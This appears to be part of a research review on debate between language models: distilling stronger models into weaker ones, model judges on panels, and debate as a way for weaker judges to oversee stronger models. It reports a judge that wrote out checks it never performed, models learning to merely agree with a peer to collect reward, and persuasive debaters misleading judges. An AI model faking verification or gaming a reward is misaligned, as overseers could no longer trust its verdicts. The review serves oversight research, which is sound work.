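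Results from tests of user pressure probably overstate how often a strong model would yield to a weaker peer that states its answer only once. They may understate the risk from a peer that argues well for a wrong answer, because the users in Basta and colleagues' tests gave the GPT-6 models no argument that could mislead them.

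## Using the stronger model as a teacher

Debate does not change a model's weights, so the weaker model keeps what it gained only if someone trains it. A debate can supply the training material in two ways.

In imitation training, researchers run debates on a set of questions, keep the responses that reached the right answer, and train the model to reproduce them from the question alone. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. If the prompt includes a peer's messages, the model learns to revise answers, which may not help it answer new questions alone.

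### Learning from debates with copies

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, used debate in place of an answer key. Three copies of a model answer a question and, if they disagree, debate it for up to five rounds. Each copy is prompted to look for errors in its own answer, criticize its peers' solutions, and change its answer only if it can add a new step of reasoning. The program saves the question, the agreed answer and a shortened explanation. The model then practices alone on the saved questions. It earns 2 points for matching the agreed answer, 0.5 for using the required format and up to 0.5 for being brief. The trained model replaces its earlier version in the panel, and the cycle can repeat.

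As the formula is written, the reward ignores the saved explanation. The debate mainly provides a target answer, so if the debaters agree on a wrong one, training pushes the model toward it.

The table shows the percent accuracy of single models on GSM-Plus, a harder version of the GSM8K word problems. The last two columns give the reported change, in points, on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

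| Model | GSM-Plus, before | GSM-Plus, reported after | GSM-Plus, mean of six settings | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 55.9 | 47.0 | +10.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.8 | 69.5 | 66.9 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 | 74.7 | 71.3 | −2.4 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.8 | 78.9 | 73.7 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7 | 53.8 | 52.2 | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 | +5.1 | +8.9 |

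All six models improved on GSM-Plus, by a reported average of 8.9 points. But Srivastava and colleagues trained each model with six combinations of training length and sampling randomness, and most of the reported scores match the model's best test score among the six. Averaged over all six combinations, the gain is 4.9 points. The improvement is still fairly dependable, since 32 of the 36 runs beat the untrained model. The risk was greater on GSM8K, where only one of the six combinations improved Llama-3.2-3B's score and two lowered it from 73% to about 3%.

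The gains carried over to other benchmarks, but the published results for models trained on one math set and tested on other benchmarks show an average gain of about 2.5 points, compared with 5.8 in the abstract. The largest gains were between GSM8K and GSM-Plus, which are closely related. On science and common-sense questions, average gains ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 points, and the smallest model lost about 2 points on common sense.

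Training a model to imitate the debates' answers worked less well than rewarding it for agreeing with them. On GSM-Plus, imitation lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 61.8% to 58.3%. The same model scored 62.7% when trained only on questions the copies had debated, and 69.5% when the training set also included questions on which they agreed at once. The larger set may explain part of this difference, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from agreement among independent answers, which a simple vote could supply without discussion.

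### Rewarding a useful exchange

Qiao and colleagues trained the weaker Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger Qwen3-4B together, having already measured how the two debated without this training. For each of 7,500 competition problems, the models held five separate debates of two rounds. Each response scored 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. To reward models for helping their peers, the program added a bonus equal to a quarter of the improvement in the peer's average accuracy in the next round. It then compared each response's total with the group's average, gave more weight to responses that the model wrote with high confidence, and updated both models' weights. Without the bonus and the confidence weighting, the models sometimes learned to reply only that they agreed with their peer.

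For comparison, the researchers trained each model separately on its own answers and then had the two debate. The table gives the weaker model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | First answer, before any exchange | After five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 54.8 |
| Each model trained alone | 38.3 | 60.2 |
| Both trained in debate | 37.6 | 66.5 |

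Training in debate made the weaker model much better at using its peer's responses but no better at solving problems alone. A better peer can't explain this gain, because the stronger model's first answers were less accurate after joint training (54.1%) than after separate training (59.3%). The weaker model learned to revise its answers, which helps only when it has another model's responses to read.

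This result leaves open whether debate can teach a model to solve problems. Training the weaker model separately didn't improve its first answers either, even though that training made fifteen passes through the data and the joint training made two. A model this small may have had little to gain from being rewarded for its own right answers.

The figure of 66.5% is also less reliable than it looks. With a reward for correctness alone, the weaker model reached 60.2% after debate. Adding only the bonus lowered that to 53.5%, and adding only the confidence weighting lowered it to 55.9%, but adding both raised it to 66.5%. It would be strange for two changes that each lowered the result to raise it together. The reported uncertainty comes from repeating the tests, not the training, so some of the differences may be due to luck in a single training run.

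Two studies with identical models suggest the same. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), including peers' messages in training improved individual accuracy in the final round of debate in seven of eight cases, but improved the accuracy of first answers in only five. *Learning from Self-Debate* found that 125 steps of training with debate data produced better debaters than 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, so extra training time can't explain the improvement. However, this result, too, measures how well the models debate.

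### From a debate with a teacher to working alone

*Debate, Reflect, and Distill* (Zhou, Huang and Liao, 2025) is the closest test of lasting learning from a stronger peer. The student, Mistral-7B, debated GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for up to four rounds per question. After each round, the program checked every answer against the answer key. Models that were wrong had to reflect on their mistakes and received feedback from the models that were right. All of this went into the next round's prompt.

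Training then had two stages. The student first learned to produce the right responses from the question alone. In the second stage, each example contained a question, the previous round's answers, reflections and feedback, and one right and one wrong response. Training made the right response more likely relative to the wrong one. After training, the student worked alone on new questions from the same subjects as the debates. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

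| Training of Mistral-7B | Computer science | Physics | Biology | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 18.5 | 49.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5's solutions | 30.7 | 30.8 | 62.8 | 16.6 | 35.2 |
| Debates, first stage only | 32.7 | 29.2 | 64.4 | 17.6 | 36.0 |
| Debates, both stages | 33.2 | 34.8 | 67.4 | 17.3 | 38.2 |

A weaker model can therefore retain much of what a stronger one shows it. But most of the gain came from one-way training on Claude's solutions, which raised the average by 11.2 points. The full debate method added another 3.0.

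We can't credit even those 3 points to two-way exchange alone, because the debates drew on three teachers instead of one and only the debate method had a second stage of training. The fairer comparison is after the first stage, when the debate method's lead over Claude's solutions was 0.8 points. The test sets were also small. Judging from the percentages, the computer science set had about 205 questions, and the full method led by five answers.

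Zhou and colleagues have better evidence that feedback on the student's own mistakes helps. They left the teachers' feedback out of the training data, then let the student check and correct each of its physics answers. It scored 32.3%, compared with 36.9% when the training data included the feedback. When they left out both the feedback and the reflections, it scored 31.4%, about the same as with Claude's solutions and no checking step.

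The gain also depends on how much room the student has to improve. The stronger Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same mathematics debates, rose only from 45.8% to 48.0%. Those debates dealt with Mistral's mistakes, so the feedback may have been less useful for a student that makes different ones.

Two newer studies leave the student out of the debate. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-32B debate one another and trained smaller models on the results, favoring solutions in which a copy corrected an initial mistake. The students, tested alone, improved by 4.8% on average. They gained 4% to 6% on the kinds of questions used in training and 1% to 3% on others. The gains were largest on tasks that need many reasoning steps and smallest on medical questions that depend on recalled facts.

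In *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two teachers debate a task. Then, at each word of the student's own attempt, each teacher gives probabilities for what should come next, with the debate transcript in its context. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teachers', and the student never sees the transcript. The table gives the average accuracy of the student, Qwen3-4B, on five sets of coding and tool-use tasks, with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B as teachers.

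| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.8 |
| Stronger teacher alone | 31.7 |
| Both teachers, without debate | 31.3 |
| Both teachers, after debate | 34.7 |

Adding the weaker teacher helped the student only when the two teachers first debated the task, without the student taking part. In the five other combinations of models tested, students taught through debate also outscored those taught by the stronger teacher alone, by 1.8 to 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues argue that a student trained by one teacher inherits its errors and that the debate removes some of them. In one coding test, the student scored 4.3 points above its larger teacher.

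### When the teacher takes over the student's work

Teaching can also harm the teacher, which may adopt the student's errors or build on its weak start. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having one model finish a conversation that another had begun. The task was to recommend a film to a simulated user with hidden tastes. The first model could ask ten questions, each about which of two films the user would prefer, and the second then had to choose a film from a new list. The score depended on how highly the user would rank the chosen film.

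Badola and colleagues give exact figures for the mixed scores. They give the other scores only as a drop of 11% from Gemini 2.5 Pro's own level and a gain of 13% over Gemini 2.0 Flash's own level. These changes could be in percentages or percentage points, so the table shows a range for each of the other scores.

| Model asking the questions | Pro recommends | Flash recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84–86 | 75.2 |
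| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.7 | 63–67 |

Pro scored about 9 or 10 points lower after Flash's questions than after its own. The paper emphasizes how much a capable model can recover in the last step, but having Pro ask the questions raised the score about as much as having it make the recommendation.

The lower score may have come from Flash asking questions that revealed too little, from Pro accepting false conclusions that Flash had written down, or both. The user's answers were reliable, since the simulated user always answered consistently. A sample conversation from the even smaller Flash-Lite contains both faults. To find out how much the user cared about soundtracks, it compared two films that both scored high on soundtrack, then concluded that the user didn't like them.

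Deleting Flash's comments and keeping only the questions and answers would separate the two causes. If Pro's score then recovered, the comments had misled it; otherwise, the questions were the cause. Badola and colleagues didn't run this test. Their experiment also differs from a debate because Pro hadn't formed its own view before reading Flash's work.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tests more directly for accepted errors by inserting misleading steps into a model's own correct reasoning and checking whether the model recovers. A second test gives the model another model's correct but unfinished solution to a problem it can't solve alone. Across 15 open models, high scores on ordinary benchmarks did not explain either ability. A strong model may therefore be a poor choice to take over a student's work, and a student with good scores may still make poor use of a hint.

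### Debating, explaining or simply answering

When all the models in a debate answer at once, the first exchange is one-way teaching, because the stronger model wrote its answer before seeing any other model's. In experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, Qwen-7B gained 21.4 points from debating GPT-OSS-120B, 16.9 of them in that exchange. At most 4.5 points could have come from the stronger model reading Qwen-7B's work and responding to it, and some of those may have come from the extra attempts.

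If so, not letting the teacher change its first answer should hurt the student little and would fully protect the teacher's score. But the teacher then can't accept corrections from the student, even when they're right. In the earlier illustration with accuracies of 80 and 60, the teacher gives up a possible 5 points but keeps all 25 questions that it alone has right. It can still read the student's attempt and explain the mistakes.

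Existing methods come close to this arrangement, but neither of the two studies below compares a teacher that may change its answer with one that may not. Zhou and colleagues let only models with right answers give feedback, which requires an answer key that is available in training but not in normal use. In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, the teachers finish their debate before they mark the student's attempt, but the paper describes experiments in which the teachers see the start of the student's response before the debate ends.

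Using the stronger model alone is the hardest alternative for debate to beat. After joint training, Qiao and colleagues' weaker model scored 66.5% at the end of a debate, while the separately trained stronger model scored 59.3% with a single answer. But the debate took ten responses, and the paper doesn't report the stronger model's score with ten attempts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single model with multi-agent systems, including a form of debate, on questions that require combining several facts. The single model did better when both had the same budget of thinking tokens.

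Teaching therefore makes most sense when the stronger model will later be unavailable or too expensive. Even then, the student may still perform poorly. After training on debates with three of the best models of the time, Mistral-7B still got more than 80% of the mathematics problems wrong.

The missing experiment would train the student on the teacher's unaided solutions, on feedback from a teacher whose answer is fixed, or on a full debate, and then test it alone on new questions. The teacher, student, training method and number of teacher tokens would be the same in all three conditions.

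## Using a capable model as a judge, or as a debater before a weaker one

A capable model can sit on a panel with weaker judges and discuss the verdict with them, but it risks giving up a correct verdict. It can also argue a case that a weaker judge decides, where the danger is that the judge can't tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

### A capable judge among weaker ones

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges of other models' work. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The questions covered mathematics, science and common sense, and each judge gave 64,824 verdicts. Some judges then debated in groups of three, using the procedure that Srivastava and colleagues had used to produce training material. If they still disagreed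 after the debate, the majority decided.

Working alone, Qwen3-4B gave the right verdict 87.8% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 86.0%. A panel of these two and Qwen2.5-3B, the least accurate of the three, scored 84.5%, lower than either of the better two alone. This was the best result for a mixed panel at the standard response length. Three other mixed panels needed a shorter response limit because their prompts had grown too long, and the best of them scored 86.0%.

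Three copies of Qwen3-4B also did worse together than one copy alone, but by only 0.8 points, so most of the mixed panel's 3.3-point loss probably came from its weaker members. Qwen3-4B ran with different sampling settings alone than in the panels, which may account for some of both losses.

When the three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first, wrong reasoning swayed a judge who was right in 35% to 40% of cases. Many of these changes can't have affected the panel's verdict, which is why the rate sounds worse than a loss of 0.8 points. There are only two possible verdicts, so three judges who disagree are split two to one. If the judge who is right is alone, the majority is already wrong, and the panel's verdict is the same whether or not that judge gives in. Giving in does remove the dissent that might have prompted someone to look again.

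The judges also had little new information to give one another, since all of them could see the reference answer. Phi-4, the most accurate judge, scored 89.6% with a one-word verdict and 87.2% when it reasoned at length. Laddha and colleagues also tried voting, using all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges, and the best panel beat Phi-4 by only 0.06 points. They don't report a vote among the members of the mixed debate panels, so the study doesn't show whether those panels would have done better without discussion.

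### Why a consensus rule exposes the judge who is right

Suppose three judges must agree on a verdict. If two of them start out right, a majority vote would already give the right verdict, so discussion can only preserve it or lose it. Requiring consensus improves on a vote only when a single judge starts out right and persuades the other two, and the requirement puts pressure on that judge to give in.

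Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested such a rule on panels of three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each panel read a debate about two scientific claims and judged which was true. To create disagreement, the researchers had told each copy to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic.

Panels in which most copies had the true belief were right 92.6% of the time after reading the debate, but only 81.9% after they had to reach consensus. The published averages imply that panels with a false majority barely improved, from about 5% to 6%. Judges in the minority changed their verdict in 53.8% of cases when the panel had to agree and in 25.1% when it didn't. Judges in the majority rarely changed theirs under either rule.

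Even without a consensus rule, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (25.8%) than they corrected a wrong one (17.7%). The copies were equally capable, so the figures reflect the influence of a majority rather than of a weaker model. They may also reflect how firmly each copy followed its instruction about what to believe.

Discussion raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different invented persona, so the improvement may have come from the personas. Carro and colleagues did not test a vote among these judges, which might have done as well as the discussion.

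A judge that rules independently can still be outvoted, but its verdict stays on record and can receive extra weight. If the judges discuss the case to reach a consensus, the record may show only that all three agreed, even if the best of them disagreed at first.

### When the judge can't see the evidence

The case for having a capable model debate before a weaker judge comes from the tradition of Irving and colleagues, in which debaters try to win a judge's verdict. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge chose between the answers without seeing the story. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge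 asked questions.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In this experiment, the judge lacked information rather than ability. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judge could trust a marked quotation without being as capable as the debater. Verified quotations help less when the judge lacks ability, because a weaker judge may have every relevant fact and still be unable to follow the argument.

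Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This raised the judge's accuracy when two debaters opposed each other, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. When a single adviser argued without an opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate.

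Later work without hidden information was less encouraging. Carro and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found debate did not consistently beat having a judge answer the question directly.

### Code and puzzles that the judge can check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer alone.

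The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. If 80% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 44%. The table gives the gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points. Its last two columns show the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own, such as tracing the code on an input. All figures except the gain are percentages.

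| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checks, proposer only | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
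| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

Debate helped three of the five pairs. The two gains on the puzzles are clearly positive but imprecise, with uncertainty ranges of about 6 to 23 points and 6 to 26 points. Judges in the successful pairs accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This matters if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake.

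The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairs succeeded. Qwen3.5-35B led its judge by 13 points and didn't help it, while Qwen3.5-122B helped its judge with a lead of less than 9. Elasky and colleagues found a better predictor in how well the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones, compared with the unaided judge. The critic was better at this in the three successful pairs and about equally good in the other two, where the judge therefore had little to learn. The judges in those two pairs also checked less of the work themselves after seeing the critic's response. Because these two problems occurred in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

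Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a debate in which the critic's objection was easy to check. The task was to build a rooted tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which comes from a star, where the root's subtree has size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has size 1. The proposed program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

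In a debate between the GPT-OSS models, the critic correctly objected that the program failed when *n* was 0. The judge wrote out checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, although the code contained no such case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. Written checks can therefore be as unreliable as the other explanations models give for their answers, and the percentages in the table may overstate how much real checking took place.

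### One critique was enough

In the successful pairs, the judge's verdict after reading only the critic's first message matched its verdict after reading the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Rebuttals had little chance to matter in this design because the critic chose whether to agree before the speeches began and couldn't change its position. Once the judge had a specific objection to check, further argument rarely added another. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still be useful in training, but they did not test this.

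For the programs written by Qwen3.5-122B, they also varied the judge and its instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own test before deciding. A simpler version left this out. The table gives macro-F1 in percent.

| Judge and instructions | Answer only | Proposer's defense | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
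| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

The gain from debate falls from 14 points to 7 with the simpler instructions, and to 2 or 3 with the larger judge, because the scores without a critic rise while the scores with one hardly change. About half of the original gain therefore came from instructions that had lowered the judge's scores without a critic.

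The stable scores also suggest that the critic's own performance limits how well the judge can do. In all three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. Anyone who wanted only the most accurate verdict could have taken the critic's without using the weaker judge. The judge would be useful if it could catch a dishonest critic, but the experiment doesn't test that because these critics were free to say what they thought.

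Extra computation doesn't explain the gain on code. When a second copy of Qwen3.5-122B proposed and defended its own answer, the smaller judge's macro-F1 rose by only 2 points, within the margin of error. With the weaker Qwen pair, the same change lowered macro-F1 by nearly 6 points.

### People and models judging similar debates

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 pairs of claims about subjects such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and quantum computers. One copy had to defend the true claim and the other the false one, each in three short speeches. The judges were either people without expertise in the subject or language models that score lower than Opus on general benchmarks. They chose between the two claims before the debate and again after it. Other judges heard a single adviser, assigned to either the true claim or the false one, and could ask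 questions.

Among 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 who heard a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had unusual room to improve, and its final score is within the margin of error of guessing. When people who read a debate and answered before discussing it are included, accuracy across all 324 rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a smaller but more dependable estimate of the gain.

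The results for models, given here without any instruction about what to believe, were mixed.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma, by far the smallest model in the table, ended up no better than guessing.

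The weaker models already knew most of the answers, so they had many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct. This could make them look worse than people at using debates, as the paper's title suggests they are. The published counts are enough to calculate how often people and Claude Sonnet 4 lost right answers (corruption) and corrected wrong ones (recovery).

| Judge | Right before | Corruption rate | Recovery rate | Change in accuracy |
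|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 48.5% | 15.9% | 34.7% | +10.2 points |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 43.9% | 41.0% | −2.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 10.5% | 17.9% | −6.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single adviser | 84.4% | 13.6% | 23.3% | −7.8 points |

Claude abandoned a smaller share of its right answers than people did. But to avoid losing accuracy, a judge that starts 85% right has to correct wrong answers at nearly six times the rate at which it abandons right ones, and Claude's correction rate was less than twice its abandonment rate. Claude would still have lost about four points if it had corrected wrong answers at the rate people did. With both of Claude's rates, people would have gained about four points. The contrast in the title therefore depends heavily on each side's starting accuracy, although people did correct a larger share of their mistakes.

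To give the models more errors to correct, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the judges to hold the true belief about each topic and half to hold the false one. Five of the models then started with accuracy between 50% and 54%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, which is similar to the gains for human judges, but changed the other three by no more than about 1.5 points. GPT-5.2 held more firmly to the false belief it had been given, and its accuracy under that instruction fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Instructed beliefs are a poor substitute for mistaken ones, because a judge that keeps an instructed belief may just be following the instruction.

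### Why the results differ

The two studies from 2026 have consistent results for the one judge they share, Gemini 3 Flash. Debate raised its macro-F1 by 14 points on the puzzles and its accuracy by 3 points on the scientific claims. The second gain is small and not statistically significant, but the model was wrong on only 7% of the claims before debate, which removed over 40% of those errors.

For the others, a likely cause is that the debates on scientific claims always included a capable model arguing for something false. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree with a correct answer, so the judge often had no false argument to resist.

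The judges also differed in what they could check. A judge can run through a program by hand or compare a grid with the examples, but can't work out from the text of a debate whether the Joint European Torus set a record for fusion energy. Khan's judges had verified quotations to check claims against, while the judges of scientific claims had only their own memory and the debaters' word. This may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with a debate than with a single adviser.

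The size of the gap in ability between debater and judge is a less convincing explanation. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debater is moderately stronger than the judge. On that account, Gemma would be too weak to follow the arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 too close to Opus to benefit. But they also assume that people are the judges furthest behind Opus, and people gained from debate. They did not vary the gap directly, and they call the idea tentative. The code and puzzle experiments measured something narrower, whether the critic judged answers better than the judge did, and no comparable figure exists for Opus on the scientific claims.

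Training may also affect how well a model judges. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues suspected that models trained to answer questions directly are unprepared to judge debates. Among the code and puzzle judges, the more capable ones were more likely to check a critic's claims. Neither study compares the same judge with and without training in judging, so the effect of training remains a guess.

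### Safeguards for a judge

The simplest safeguard is to record the judge's verdict before it reads what anyone else says, because otherwise there is no record of a correct verdict that it later abandons. Collecting this verdict in a separate conversation is safer, because the models that Qu and colleagues tested tended to stick to reasoning they had already written.

Dissent is worth keeping for the same reason. When people discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy stayed at about 63%, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When Carro and colleagues combined three people's separate verdicts, weighted by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the same method was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the copies were forced to reach a consensus. A split vote is also a reason to review the case.

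People's confidence after a debate was a fair guide to their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Confidence is a much less useful guide after hearing from a single adviser, who raised confidence more than the debate did but didn't improve accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues recommend running a trial on questions with known answers before relying on debate. The trial should compare the judge alone with the critic alone, and someone should read the transcripts to see whether the judge tests objections or merely summarizes them. If the critic is no better than the judge, debate will probably add nothing. If the critic is much better, one critique is likely to be as useful as a long exchange and takes less compute. A small trial will detect only large effects. Even with nearly a thousand programming problems, their experiment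 could not reliably detect gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

The answer key needs checking as well. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to faulty tasks, and an automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series covering every day from a start date to an end date, both included. January 1 to January 10 is ten days, but the test accepted only nine, so a judge that approved a correct program was marked wrong.

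Telling a judge to be strict is a doubtful safeguard. The skeptical instructions lowered Qwen3.5-35B's score by about 8 points when it judged without a critic. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, a prompt to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length, because it began to reject correct solutions. But removing the skeptical instructions made GPT-OSS-20B worse, partly because more of its verdicts came back in a format the program couldn't read. The trial should therefore test the instructions with the judge that will use them.

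Judges can also favor an argument because of its position or length. Khan and colleagues showed each debate to the model judges twice, with the debaters in opposite order, and limited the number of words. Swapping the order doubles the verdicts needed, but a verdict that changes with the order is a sign that the judge wasn't responding to the arguments alone.
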